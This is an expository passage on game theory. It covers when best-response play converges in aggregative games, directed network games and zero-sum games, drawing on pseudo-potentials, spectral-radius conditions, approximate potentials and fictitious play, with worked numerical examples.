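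For complements the signs are reversed, so P is the sum of the products xᵢxⱼ minus the sum of the functions Fᵢ. Each threshold is now one half less than the smallest total against which the best response is k or more. In the small coordination game from the first section, with A as 0 and B as 1, both thresholds are 1/2, and P is 0 at both equilibria and −1/2 at the other two profiles. P does not reflect both players' preference for (B,B), because it is built from best responses alone.

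The construction goes back to Huang's 2002 doctoral thesis on fictitious play. Dubey, Haimanko and Zapechelnyuk (2006), in *Strategic complements and substitutes, and potential games*, adapted it to aggregative games and called the function a pseudo-potential. Given the other players' choices, any choice by a player that maximises the pseudo-potential is a best response, but when best responses tie, some of them may not maximise it. If best responses are unique, a pseudo-potential is a best-response potential. Dubey and his co-authors used it to show that output competition has a pure equilibrium even when firms can produce only whole units.

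### What the sum contributes

The same idea gives a direct proof that play cannot cycle. Suppose that best responses fall as the others' total rises, and that play cycles. Each move can be split into steps of one unit. Over the cycle, every step up from k − 1 to k by player i is matched by a step down from k to k − 1. Player i steps up only when the others' total is below θᵢ(k) and steps down only when it is above θᵢ(k). The others' totals at the steps down therefore add up to more than those at the steps up.

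But when player i adds one unit, the sum of the products xᵢxⱼ rises by the others' total. The difference between the two sums is therefore how much the sum of products falls over the cycle. Play returns to where it started, so this difference is zero, which is a contradiction.

In 2004, Kukushkin proved the result for complements by assuming a cycle and deriving a contradiction, without constructing a potential. For substitutes, he built on a construction that the economist William Novshek had used in 1985 to prove that equilibria exist. In *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* (2005), Kukushkin describes both Novshek's construction and the function P as tricks "defying any explanation". Each covers games that the other does not. Novshek's construction works for some finite games in which players respond to a separable combination of choices that is not a sum. P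 also works when the influence between players differs from pair to pair, as long as it is the same in both directions. Kukushkin considered P more useful.

### Which potential the three firms lack

The three-firm game has no exact potential. To see this, keep firm 3 at 0 and take firms 1 and 2 around a square of profiles:

1. From (0,0) to (1,0), firm 1 gains 29.5.
2. From (1,0) to (1,2), firm 2 gains 43.
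3. From (1,2) to (0,2), firm 1 loses 21.5.
4. From (0,2) to (0,0), firm 2 loses 53.

The changes add up to −2. An exact potential would change by the same amounts and return to its starting value, so the changes would have to add up to zero.

Monderer and Shapley found another function for firms with the same constant cost per unit, the product of all outputs and the profit per unit. With no costs, this is the function in the last column of the table above. When one firm changes its output, the function changes by that firm's payoff change times the product of the others' outputs. If the others all produce something, the function therefore rises exactly when that firm's payoff does. But it is zero whenever any firm produces nothing, so it stays at zero during the first two moves from (0,0,0).

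The game in this example has an ordinal potential. No firm gains by shutting down while the price is positive, so profiles with a positive price can be ranked by the number of producing firms, with ties broken by the product of those firms' outputs and the price. Profiles with a negative price rank below all of these, and among them lower total output ranks higher. Of the three kinds of potential, this game lacks only the exact one.

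If the firms had different costs per unit, the product function would no longer work, but the substitutes condition would still hold because a firm's own costs do not depend on what the others produce. P would only need new thresholds, taken from each firm's new list of best responses.

### Accepting any improvement

An aggregative game with a best-response potential need not have an ordinal potential. In the three-facility game from the first section, suppose player 1's facilities are numbered in the order 2, 3, 1 and player 2's in the order 1, 3, 2. Both players' payoffs then satisfy the complements condition, so best-response play must stop. But the game has no ordinal potential, so players in aggregative games who switch to any strategy that improves their payoff may never settle.

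Choosing randomly among improvements can help play converge. *Better-reply dynamics and global convergence to Nash equilibrium in aggregative games* (Dindoš and Mezzetti, 2006) studies a random process in which players move towards better replies. Each player's payoff depends on their own action and the sum of all actions, and is quasi-concave in their own action, so it has no separate peaks. The paper proves that the process converges to an equilibrium from any start if actions are substitutes for all players, or complements for all players, near each equilibrium that is stable when players adjust gradually towards their best replies. Elsewhere, actions may be substitutes for some players and complements for others.

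### Ties

Ties can produce cycles when choices are substitutes. Kukushkin (2013), in *Approximate Nash equilibrium under the single crossing conditions*, gives an example with three players:

- Player 1 chooses a number from 0 to 4. The best response is 4 to a total of 0, any of 1, 2 and 3 to totals from 1 to 5, and 0 to a total of 6.
- Player 2 chooses a number from 0 to 5. The best response is 5 to totals up to 2 and 0 to higher ones.
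- Player 3 chooses 0 or 1. The best response is 1 to totals up to 4 and 0 to higher ones.

Best responses can take play from (3,0,0) through (4,0,0), (4,0,1), (1,0,1), (1,5,1), (0,5,1), (0,5,0) and (3,5,0) back to (3,0,0). The cycle depends on how player 1 breaks ties. Player 1 chooses 1 when the others' choices sum to 1 and 3 when they sum to 5, so in these two cases it chooses more when the others choose more.

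Play from (3,0,0) would stop at (3,0,1) if player 1 always picked 3 from the tied choices, and at (1,5,0) if player 1 always picked 1. Kukushkin showed more generally that cycles cannot occur if each player breaks ties by a fixed rule under which the choice never rises when the others' total rises.

The strict inequality in the substitutes condition rules out this example because it prevents the same two choices from tying at two different totals. A tie at a single total is harmless. Suppose 1 and 3 are both best responses to some total but 2 is not. P then has the same value at all three, so a move from 2 to 3 does not raise it. But 2 is not a best response to any total, so a player who leaves it never returns. Kukushkin's 2005 proof therefore ranks profiles first by which players' choices are best responses to some total, and then by P.

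For complements, the weak inequality is enough to avoid this problem. If the three players in the example have the same payoff tables but respond to the sum instead of its negative, no cycle exists. Kukushkin found that with three players, the weak inequality is enough if the number of substitute pairs is 0 or 2, but not if it is 1 or 3. The pattern can be seen by numbering one player's choices backwards, which turns substitutes into complements in a two-player game. With three players, it reverses the relation in two of the three pairs, so the number of substitute pairs stays even or stays odd.

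### How many moves it takes

The function P also bounds how long play can last. Suppose n players choose whole numbers from 0 to m and best responses are unique. The thresholds lie halfway between whole numbers, so each best-response move raises P by at least 1/2. They also lie between −1/2 and (n − 1)m + 1/2, so |P| is at most nm((n − 1)m + 1)/2. Play therefore stops after at most 2nm((n − 1)m + 1) moves.

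The bound is 1,800 moves for thirty players with two choices each, and 65,360 for the ten firms at the start of this section. In the three-firm example, P ranges from −1.5 to 11, so no path has more than 25 moves. These bounds hold for any order of moves, counting only switches that raise the mover's payoff. In games where all players receive the same payoff, by contrast, paths can be exponentially long.

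Yakov Babichenko obtained a faster rate for large n-player games in which each player has two choices, responds only to how many others make each choice, and has little influence on anyone else. He described a form of best-response play that comes close to equilibrium within O(n log n) steps.

### Moving at the same time

The theorem does not cover simultaneous moves. From (0,0,0), all three firms switch to 3. Each then faces a total of 6 from the other two and switches back to 0, so play alternates between the two profiles forever. Simultaneous play reaches an equilibrium from 15 of the 64 starting profiles. From 41 it ends up alternating between (0,0,0) and (3,3,3), and from the remaining 8 between (1,1,1) and (2,2,2). With inertia, play reaches an equilibrium with probability one, as it does in every weakly acyclic game.

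Simultaneous play can also cycle when choices are complements, as the small coordination game shows, but it converges if best responses are unique and every player starts at the lowest choice. No choice can fall in the first round. Higher choices by the others then raise a player's best response or leave it unchanged, so no choice ever falls. Because the game is finite, choices must eventually stop rising, and play is then at an equilibrium. The same argument works in reverse when every player starts at the highest choice.

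### Other ways of combining choices

Both proofs need a function like the sum of products, which gives every pair of players the same term. In 2010 Martin Kaae Jensen described a wide class of rules for which such a function exists. *Cournot tâtonnement in aggregative games with monotone best responses* (Kukushkin, 2015) uses the same class. Each player i responds to a single number σᵢ that depends on the others' choices. The same function g of the whole profile must work for every player: apart from a term that player i cannot affect, g depends only on σᵢ and the player's own choice xᵢ. The effect of σᵢ on g must also grow with xᵢ.

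For substitutes, σᵢ is minus the others' total and g is minus the sum of the products xᵢxⱼ. If g is instead x₁x₂x₃, each of the three players responds to the product of the other two choices. If g is x₁x₂x₃ − x₁x₂, player 1 responds to x₂(x₃ − 1), so a higher choice by player 2 raises player 1's choice if x₃ is above 1 and lowers it if x₃ is below 1. If best responses rise in σᵢ, sequential play in finite games of this kind cannot cycle, even when the players' choices are substitutes in some cases and complements in others.

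Some aggregation rules outside Jensen's class also prevent best-response cycles. Kukushkin proved that there are none when players respond to the smallest or the largest of the others' choices, and either every player's best response increases as that choice rises or every player's decreases.

A pure equilibrium may not exist when players respond to sums of vectors rather than sums of single numbers. In an example from Kukushkin, three players each decide whether to make their own product. Player 1 wants to produce only if player 2 does not, player 2 only if player 3 does not, and player 3 only if player 1 does not. Because the total is listed by product, players can respond to individual rivals rather than only to total output, and the game has no pure equilibrium. The same can happen with sums of single numbers if player 2's sum leaves out player 3 but player 3's sum includes player 2.

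If best responses do not depend only on the sum of others' choices, a game with substitutes may have no pure equilibrium. In a finite game with complements, Kukushkin's 2013 results imply that some best-response path still leads from every profile to an equilibrium. Play can cycle when there are three or more players, but it still reaches an equilibrium if they move in random order. When players respond only to the sum, play stops whatever order they move in.

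### Choices from a continuum

If firms can produce any amount within a range, play may approach an equilibrium without reaching it. The function P still helps if best responses do not jump, or if at every jump the values on both sides are best responses. Kukushkin showed in 2014 that every best-response path in a two-player game then approaches the set of equilibria. With more players, he proved the same when best responses are unique, provided that no player waits more than a fixed number of moves for a chance to respond. Without such a schedule, each starting point has at least one path that approaches the set of equilibria.

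If best responses jump in other ways, play may converge to a point that is not an equilibrium, as the first section showed for a game with ties. This can happen even when best responses are unique, as in an example from Kukushkin's 2015 paper. Two players choose numbers from 0 to 2, and each player's best response to the other's choice x is x/2 + 1/2 if x is below 1 and x/2 + 1 otherwise. If both start below 1, their choices approach (1,1), although the only equilibrium is (2,2).

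When payoffs are discontinuous, a player may have no best response, because every choice can be improved on slightly. In *Better response dynamics and Nash equilibrium in discontinuous games*, Kukushkin (2017) shows that a pure equilibrium still exists for Jensen's rules under conditions on the discontinuities. From any starting point, a finite number of improving moves can then bring play arbitrarily close to the set of equilibria.

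## Directed network games

The function P from the previous section works only if the two players in each pair influence each other equally, though influence can differ from pair to pair. Many relationships are lopsided. A city that pollutes a river harms the cities downstream, which cannot harm it back, and a parasite gains from the host it harms. *Best-response dynamics in directed network games* (Bayer, Kozics and Szőke, 2023) identifies two classes of lopsided networks in which sequential best-response play still converges. Both can be recognised from the table of weights alone.

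In their model, each player i chooses a number xᵢ between 0 and some upper limit, such as how much of a good to produce. Each unit costs the player a fixed amount. The benefit depends on the player's own output plus a weighted sum of the others' outputs, and each extra unit of this total is worth less than the one before. A player whose neighbours produce nothing stops at the point where another unit is no longer worth its cost. This amount is the player's target tᵢ. If the others do produce, player i adds just enough to bring the total to the same target, so the best response is

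tᵢ − Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ (summed over the other players j),

or the nearest value in the player's range if this falls outside it. The weight wᵢⱼ measures how strongly player j's output affects player i. If it is positive, player i produces less when player j produces more. If it is negative, player i produces more, and if it is zero, player i ignores player j. Nothing requires wᵢⱼ to equal wⱼᵢ. Best responses vary continuously with the others' choices, so every such game has at least one pure equilibrium.

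### Two cycles

Suppose three players form a one-way ring. Player 1 responds only to player 3, player 2 only to player 1, and player 3 only to player 2. All three weights and targets are 1, and outputs range from 0 to 1. Each player's best response is then 1 minus the output of the player it responds to. From (1,0,0), play goes through

(1,0,1), (0,0,1), (0,1,1), (0,1,0), (1,1,0) and back to (1,0,0).

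At each of these profiles exactly one player wants to move, so no order of moves leads out of the cycle. The only equilibrium is (1/2,1/2,1/2), which play starting from zeros and ones cannot reach because the best response to 0 is 1 and the best response to 1 is 0. A ring of four players, by contrast, has equilibria in which every second player produces 1 and the others nothing, and some orders of moves reach one of these equilibria.

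The same cycle can occur when influence runs in both directions. In a 2022 working paper version, Bayer and colleagues gave the ring a weight of w in one direction and w + 1 in the other. Play from (1/(w + 1), 0, 0) follows the same six steps, with 1/(w + 1) in place of 1. With weights of 9 and 10, for example, the players alternate between 0 and 0.1, even though the players in each pair influence each other almost equally.

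The other example has a host, player 1, and a parasite, player 2. Both have a target of 1, and the weights are w₁₂ = −2 and w₂₁ = 0.5. The host's best response is therefore 1 + 2x₂, because it works harder to offset the damage, and the parasite's is 1 − 0.5x₁, because it lives off the host's output. If the host can produce at least 2, play from (1,0) runs as follows:

1. The parasite becomes active, which gives (1,0.5).
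2. The host raises its output to compensate, which gives (2,0.5).
3. The parasite now gets all it needs from the host and stops producing, which gives (2,0).
4. The host returns to its target, which gives (1,0).

The equilibrium is (1.5, 0.25). If the parasite starts at 0.1 instead, the host picks 1.2, the parasite 0.4, the host 1.8 and the parasite 0.1 again, so play cycles from there too. The 2021 preprint gives general conditions for the four-step cycle. The product of the two weights must be at least 1 in absolute value, the parasite must want to produce something when the host is at its target, and both ranges must be wide enough. If the product is smaller, each exchange shrinks the parasite's distance from equilibrium, and play converges.

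### The first test: can a change of units make the weights symmetric?

Two players' weights on each other may differ simply because the players measure their outputs in different units. If each player i's output is expressed as yᵢ = aᵢxᵢ, with aᵢ > 0, the weight of player j on player i becomes wᵢⱼaᵢ/aⱼ. Rescaling does not change which moves are best responses, so it cannot affect whether play converges. If some choice of units makes all the weights symmetric, the convergence result for symmetric networks applies.

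Bayer and colleagues proved that such units exist exactly when the network meets two conditions:

- The weights wᵢⱼ and wⱼᵢ always have the same sign, or are both zero.
- Around every loop of three or more players, the product of the weights is the same in both directions.

The one-way ring and the host and parasite fail the sign condition. The ring with weights of 9 and 10 passes it but fails the loop condition, because the products of the weights in the two directions around the ring are 729 and 1,000.

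Consider these weights for three players:

| | on player 1 | on player 2 | on player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Influence of player 1** | – | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Influence of player 2** | 1.6 | – | 0.4 |
| **Influence of player 3** | 3.2 | 1.6 | – |

All the weights are positive, and the products in the two directions around the only loop are equal, with w₁₂w₂₃w₃₁ = 1.6 × 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.512 and w₁₃w₃₂w₂₁ = 3.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.512. The weight matrix is therefore symmetrizable.

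We can find the units by setting a₁ = 1 and applying aⱼ = aᵢ√(wᵢⱼ/wⱼᵢ) to one link after another. This gives a₂ = 2 and a₃ = 4, and all six weights become 0.8. In larger networks, it is easier to compute the units this way and check whether the new weights are symmetric than to list every loop.

In the original units, the best-response potential is

φ(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ²tᵢxᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ²wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where the double sum includes each player's weight of 1 on its own output. This is the function P from the previous section, with a weight on each pair of players and the new units converted back into the old ones. As a function of xᵢ alone, it is a parabola that peaks at player i's best response before the range is applied.

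No other directed network has a quadratic best-response potential. The slope of such a function in xᵢ would have to be proportional to the gap between xᵢ and player i's best response. Each weight wᵢⱼ would then equal dᵢsᵢⱼ, where dᵢ is positive and sᵢⱼ = sⱼᵢ. It follows that wᵢⱼ and wⱼᵢ would have the same sign, and the product of the weights around any loop would be the same in both directions. A network that fails either condition may still have a potential of another kind.

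Passing the first test guarantees convergence to an equilibrium if the game has only finitely many equilibria and players revise regularly, with the same limit on waiting times as in Kukushkin's result for continuous choices. Regular revision ensures that every player eventually stays close to a best response, so play stays close to the set of equilibria. If there are only finitely many equilibria, play cannot drift from one to another.

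The finiteness condition holds for almost every combination of targets, so it rarely matters. It fails, for instance, if two players have weights of 1 on each other and both have a target of 1, because every pair of outputs that adds up to 1 is an equilibrium. If player 2's target falls to 0.9, the only equilibrium is (1,0). From (0.5,0.4), player 1 moves to 0.6, player 2 to 0.3, player 1 to 0.7, and so on until player 2 produces nothing.

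The test does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. If both weights are 1.5 and both targets are 1, the equilibria are (1,0), (0,1) and (0.4,0.4). From (0,0), whoever moves first produces 1, and the other produces nothing from then on.

The test also does not cover simultaneous moves, which can cycle here as they did for the three firms in the previous section. In the three-player example with targets of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, simultaneous play from (0, 0, 0) alternates forever between that point and (1, 0.5, 0.25). The only equilibrium is about (0.38, 0.19, 0.10). If the players take turns in a fixed order, play approaches this equilibrium, and each full round shrinks the distance to it by about 28% on average.

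### The second test: is the total influence small enough?

The other test uses only the sizes of the weights. It is based on the matrix of absolute values of the weights players place on each other, with zeros on the diagonal. Bayer and colleagues proved that if the spectral radius of this matrix (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1, the game has exactly one equilibrium. Sequential best-response play then converges to it from any starting point and in any order of moves, as long as every player keeps getting turns.

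With two players, the spectral radius is √|w₁₂w₂₁|, which is exactly 1 for the host and parasite. A large weight in one direction is therefore harmless if the weight in the other is small enough. *Real and Complex Monotone Communication Games* (Scutari, Facchinei and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with weights of 4 and −1/8, which meets the condition because its spectral radius is about 0.71.

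The proof again changes the units. The spectral radius is below 1 exactly when some choice of units makes the absolute weights on every player add up to less than 1. Let γ be the largest of these sums and D the largest distance, in the new units, between any player's choice and that player's equilibrium choice.

The weighted sum that a player responds to differs from its equilibrium value by at most γD, so the player's best response is within γD of their equilibrium choice. Cutting best responses off at the ends of the range cannot move two of them further apart, so the bound still holds.

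If all players move at once, the largest distance shrinks from D to at most γD in every round, so simultaneous play also converges, unlike under the first test. If players move one at a time, the largest distance is at most γD once everyone has moved. Two different equilibria cannot exist, because the same argument would make the distance between them smaller than itself.

A game that passes this test also has a best-response potential, although usually not a quadratic one. The potential is minus the sum of the players' distances from their best responses before the range is applied, with each player i's distance weighted by aᵢ. A player who moves to a best response reduces their own term in the sum. The move may increase the other players' terms, but the weights can be chosen so that these increases always add up to less than the reduction.

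If all three weights in the one-way ring equal δ, its spectral radius is also δ. Suppose δ is below 1 and the players move in the order 3, 1, 2 from (1,0,0). Their successive choices are 1, 1 − δ, 1 − δ + δ² and so on, which approach the equilibrium value 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the first five choices are 1, 0.1, 0.91, 0.181 and 0.837, and the 38th is the first within 0.01 of the equilibrium value, 0.526. With δ = 0.5, the seventh choice is the first that close to equilibrium. If δ is 1 or more, the original six-step cycle returns, because a player who faces an output of 1 produces nothing.

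Neither test implies the other. The three-player example has a spectral radius of 1.6, so it passes only the first test. The ring with δ = 0.9 passes only the second, because its links run one way.

### Networks without loops

In some networks, no chain of influence returns to its starting point. Cities along a river are an example if each is affected only by cities upstream. The players can then be numbered so that each responds only to players with lower numbers. All the eigenvalues of the matrix of weights are therefore 0, and the network passes the second test however large the weights are.

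Play in such a network reaches the equilibrium exactly. Player 1 responds to nobody, so it moves to its target at its first turn and stays there. Player 2 then settles at its next turn, and the remaining players settle in order after it. If the players move from upstream to downstream, one round is enough. If they move in the opposite order or all at once, play needs at most as many rounds as there are players.

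The same idea helps with some networks that fail both tests. If a fourth player who responds only to player 3, with weight 0.5, joins the three-player example, the one-way link violates the sign condition and the spectral radius is still 1.6. But the first three players don't respond to player 4, so their play converges as before, and player 4's best response converges because player 3's output does.

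A large network can therefore be split into groups within which influence runs in loops. If play in the upstream groups converges, play also converges in any downstream group that passes the second test, because the shrinking of distances makes the effects of fading disturbances die out. Bayer and colleagues leave open the general question of which directed networks lead to convergence.

### Steps that miss the best response

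Bayer and colleagues consider two kinds of move for players who may not hit their best responses exactly. In the first, a player moves towards the best response without passing it and closes at least a fixed share of the distance. In the second, the player may also overshoot, as long as the distance to the best response shrinks by at least a fixed factor.

Under either test, play still converges when players move only part of the way to their best responses. Under the second test, suppose each step leaves at most a share β of the distance to the best response. The bound on the share of the distance to equilibrium left after everyone has moved then rises from γ to 1 − (1 − γ)(1 − β). In the ring with δ = 0.9, always moving halfway raises the bound from 0.9 to 0.95, so convergence may be slower but is still certain.

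Under the first test, overshooting does not prevent convergence, given the same conditions on equilibria and revision. The potential is a parabola in each player's own choice, with its peak at the best response, so any move that ends closer to the best response raises the potential, whichever side it lands on.

Under the second test, players can overshoot their best responses and cycle again. In the ring with δ = 0.9, a player at 1 who faces an output of 1 has a best response of 0.1. Moving to 0 instead still counts as an improvement, because it reduces the distance to the best response from 0.9 to 0.1. A player at 0 who faces an output of 0 moves to 1, which is the best response. With these moves, play repeats the six profiles of the original cycle forever.

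The overshoot in this cycle is one ninth of the distance to the best response, or about 11%. The argument for the second test still works with smaller overshoots, provided every move reduces the player's distance from the best response to at most a fraction α of its old value, with α below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). This limit is about 5% for the ring with δ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5 it is 33%, so players in networks with weak links can be much less precise.

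### Conditions for other payoffs

The second test also works when best responses are nonlinear. Scutari and colleagues consider games in which each player minimises a smooth cost that is convex in the player's own choice. They replace the weight of player j on player i with the largest effect that j's choice can have on i's marginal cost, divided by the smallest curvature of i's cost in i's own choice. If the matrix of these ratios has a spectral radius below 1, the equilibrium is unique and best-response play converges to it.

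This result covers sequential and simultaneous moves, as well as schedules in which some players move more often than others or respond to outdated choices. It requires only that every player keeps moving and that each outdated choice eventually drops out of use. The application is a set of radio links that choose their transmission power and interfere with one another, and that would be hard to synchronize.

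Scutari and colleagues also bound the number of rounds of simultaneous play needed to reach a given accuracy. In the ring with δ = 0.9, starting from (1,0,0), the bound guarantees that play is within 0.01 of equilibrium after 66 rounds, but play is already that close after 43.

*A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) gives three conditions, each based on a simpler measure of the network. The row-sum norm is the largest total weight on any one player. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can multiply a vector's length. The third measure is the absolute value of the smallest eigenvalue, which is negative in any symmetric network of positive weights. If best responses have the form used above, each condition requires its measure to be below 1.

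The first two conditions guarantee a unique equilibrium and convergence in both continuous time and simultaneous play. The spectral radius never exceeds either norm, so any network that meets one of these conditions also passes the second test. The eigenvalue condition guarantees a unique equilibrium in symmetric networks where players produce less when their neighbours produce more. Under further assumptions, Parise and Ozdaglar also use it to prove convergence in continuous time, but it does not guarantee that simultaneous play converges.

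The table applies the four conditions to four-player networks from their paper, in which every link has the same positive weight. It gives the value that the weight must stay below.

| Network | Spectral radius | Spectral norm | Row sums | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone influences everyone | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Circle, each pair of neighbours influences each other | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
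| Lopsided network, two influences on each player | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.5 | – |
| One player influences the other three | no limit | 0.58 | 1 | – |

In the last network, the spectral norm grows with the number of players, so the condition based on it becomes harder to meet. The row-sum condition does not change, since each follower responds to only one player. The spectral radius is 0 because the network has no directed cycles.

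When everyone influences everyone, the eigenvalue condition allows any weight below 1 however many players there are, while the other three limits shrink towards zero as the number of players grows. However, the eigenvalue condition does not guarantee that simultaneous play converges. In the three-player example, the smallest eigenvalue in the new units is −0.8, so the equilibrium is unique, but simultaneous play can still cycle.

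The norm conditions also cover best responses that rise and then fall. In Parise and Ozdaglar's model of races, players' efforts lie between a and b, and each player responds to z, a weighted average of the neighbours' efforts. The best response is a + γz(b − z), or b if that is lower. Players try harder in a close race and ease off when they fall behind. The slope of this response is at most γb in absolute value, so the row-sum condition holds if γb is below 1. For efforts between 1 and 5, this means γ below 0.2.

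### Approximate potentials

A network may fail both tests and still be nearly symmetric. *Asymmetric Network Games* (Rokade, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses an approximate potential for games on such networks. A function φ is an α-potential if, whenever one player changes their choice, the change in φ differs from the change in that player's payoff by at most α. An exact potential is the case α = 0.

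Suppose players switch to a best response only if it raises their payoff by more than α + ε, for some small ε > 0. Every move then raises φ by more than ε. Since φ is bounded, play stops after a finite number of moves, at a profile where no player can gain more than α + ε by switching. Rokade and colleagues prove a similar result for players who all move at once, each taking a step in the direction that raises their own payoff. If payoffs are concave in a player's own choice and the steps are small enough, play ends up where no player can gain more than 2α by switching.

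If payoffs are quadratic and lead to the best responses used in this section, an α-potential comes from replacing each pair of weights by its average. The value of α is then

α = ½ × (largest possible choice, in absolute value) × (width of the widest range) × (largest total asymmetry of any player).

A player's total asymmetry is the sum of |wᵢⱼ − wⱼᵢ| over all the other players j. In one of the paper's examples, four friends place weights between 0.90 and 0.99 on one another and make choices from −1 to 1. Here α is 0.33, and the highest payoff any player can get is 3.30. Play therefore always stops at a point where nobody can gain much more than a tenth of that maximum.

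The guarantee is useful only if α is small compared with the players' payoffs. In the ring with weights of 9 and 10, α is 1 if choices range from 0 to 1. In equilibrium each player produces 0.05 and, with quadratic payoffs, earns 0.00125. A guarantee that nobody can gain more than 1 therefore gives almost no information about how close play is to equilibrium. Each move in the cycle raises the mover's payoff by only 0.005, so players who ignore such small gains would stay where they are on the cycle.

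A change of units can reduce α. In the three-player example with weights between 0.2 and 3.2, the formula gives α = 2.1 if choices range from 0 to 1. In units that make all the weights 0.8, α is 0. But the gains are then measured in rescaled payoffs, with player i's payoff multiplied by aᵢ², so a given gain for player 3 counts 16 times as much as the same gain for player 1.

Rokade and colleagues also simulated 100 networks of 100 players with choices from −1 to 1. Every player influenced every other, with weights very close to 1 or −1, and the two weights between any pair of players were almost always nearly equal. The spectral norm averaged about 19 and the row-sum norm was 99, both far above the limit of 1, but α averaged only 0.00008.

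Players who moved only for gains above 2α stopped in all 100 networks, after 851 moves on average. Exact best-response play converged within 10,000 moves in 89 of them, taking 1,828 moves on average when it did. The other 11 runs may have been cycling or slow. Ignoring small gains did not lower the average total payoff, which was 1,325 with the 2α threshold and 1,274 under exact best responses in the networks where every method converged.

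## Best responses in mixed strategies and fictitious play

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the sides match and pays 1 if they differ. Whoever loses wants to turn the coin over, so best-response play cycles through all four profiles, as in the opposed-payoff game from the first section.

In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time. Players who best respond to each other's latest choice never reach it. If they instead shift their mixed strategies gradually toward a best response, those strategies converge to the equilibrium. If they respond to the average of each other's past choices, as in fictitious play, the averages converge to it.

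### Moving gradually towards a best response

In continuous-time best-response dynamics, introduced in the first section, mixed strategies follow the rule

dx/dt ∈ BR(x) − x

This rule is a differential inclusion, which gives a set of allowed velocities at each point, whereas an ordinary differential equation gives only one. A path solves the inclusion if its velocity belongs to the set at almost every moment. *Best-response Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Leslie, Perkins and Xu, 2020) notes that a solution exists from every starting point.

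Let p and q be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 show heads in matching pennies. Player 1's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so player 1 moves towards heads while q is above 1/2, and player 2 moves towards heads while p is below 1/2. Suppose both start at heads, so p = q = 1. Player 1 stays there while q falls to 1/2, which it reaches at t = 0.69. Player 1 then turns towards tails, and p reaches 1/2 when q is 1/4. Player 2 then turns back towards heads, and q reaches 1/2 when p is 1/3.

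Each time one probability crosses 1/2, the other is closer to 1/2 than at the previous crossing. The distances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on, so the path spirals into the equilibrium. The best responses still cycle through the same four profiles forever.

### Fictitious play

George W. Brown described fictitious play in 1951 as a way to calculate the value of a zero-sum game, the average payoff that player 1 can guarantee. Each player best-responds to past frequencies as if the opponent always used the same mixed strategy. If x(n) is the profile of frequencies after n rounds and b(n) is a best response to it, then

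x(n + 1) = x(n) + (b(n) − x(n))/(n + 1).

Each round moves the frequencies towards the latest choices, but by a smaller fraction of the distance as the history grows. The continuous version, with T for elapsed time, is

dX/dT ∈ (BR(X) − X)/T.

Only the division by T distinguishes this from best-response dynamics, and a change of clock removes it. Let T = eᵗ. A short interval dt on the new clock then covers T·dt on the old one, so

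dX/dt = T · dX/dT ∈ BR(X) − X.

The two rules therefore follow the same paths at different speeds, which is how Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat state the equivalence. In *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play Algorithm in Repeated Games*, Wu, Mu and Yang (2024) solve both rules explicitly between switches. Each solution is a straight line from the point of the last switch towards the current pair of best responses. In matching pennies, the spiral turns at t = 0.69, 1.39, 1.79 and 2.08, which correspond to T = 2, 4, 6 and 8 in fictitious play.

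Brown's own version differs slightly from the modern one in that players update their frequencies in turn rather than at the same time. Berger shows in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that this order allows a very simple proof of convergence in ordinal potential games without ties.

### Why the gap closes in zero-sum games

Leslie and colleagues credit the next result to Harris (1998) and to Hofbauer and Sorin (2006). Let r(x₁, x₂) be player 1's expected payoff, so that player 2 receives −r(x₁, x₂), and let b₁ and b₂ be current best responses. Player 1 could gain r(b₁, x₂) − r(x₁, x₂) by switching, and player 2 could gain r(x₁, x₂) − r(x₁, b₂). The duality gap is the sum of these gains:

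w = r(b₁, x₂) − r(x₁, b₂)

It is never negative, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. The payoff at any profile also differs from the value of the game by at most w. The proof tracks w along a path:

1. While the best responses stay the same, r(b₁, x₂) changes only because x₂ moves, with velocity b₂ − x₂. The payoff is linear in each player's mixture, so this term changes at the rate r(b₁, b₂) − r(b₁, x₂).
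2. For the same reason, r(x₁, b₂) changes at the rate r(b₁, b₂) − r(x₁, b₂).
3. Subtracting the second rate from the first cancels r(b₁, b₂), which leaves dw/dt = −r(b₁, x₂) + r(x₁, b₂) = −w.
4. When a player's best response changes, the old and new choices give the same payoff at that instant, so w does not jump.

Hence w(t) = e⁻ᵗw(0), and play approaches the set of equilibria from every starting point. Since T = eᵗ, the gap under continuous fictitious play is its value at T = 1 divided by T, the length of the history.

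In matching pennies, w = |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|. It starts at 2 and falls to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 at the turning points T = 2, 4, 6 and 8, which matches the formula 2/T.

### Rounds instead of continuous time

Players who move in rounds overshoot. The table shows the first 21 rounds of matching pennies when both players start with heads and pick heads whenever they have two best responses. The last three columns give the position at the end of each run.

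| Rounds | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's share of heads | Player 2's share of heads | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2–3 | heads | tails | 1 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| 4–6 | tails | tails | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.67 |
| 7–10 | tails | heads | 3/10 | 1/2 | 0.40 |
| 11–15 | heads | heads | 8/15 | 2/3 | 0.40 |
| 16–21 | heads | tails | 2/3 | 10/21 | 0.38 |

Each run is one round longer than the one before. The gap does not fall steadily. It is 0.29 after round 14, when player 1 has shown heads exactly half the time. Player 2 is therefore indifferent and picks heads again in round 15. Player 1 also shows heads, and the gap rises to 0.40.

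The continuous-time proof does not cover such jumps, but Robinson's *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) does. It proves Brown's conjecture that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the duality gap of the frequencies tends to zero under fictitious play in rounds. The theorem holds whether the players move together or in turn, and however they choose among tied best responses.

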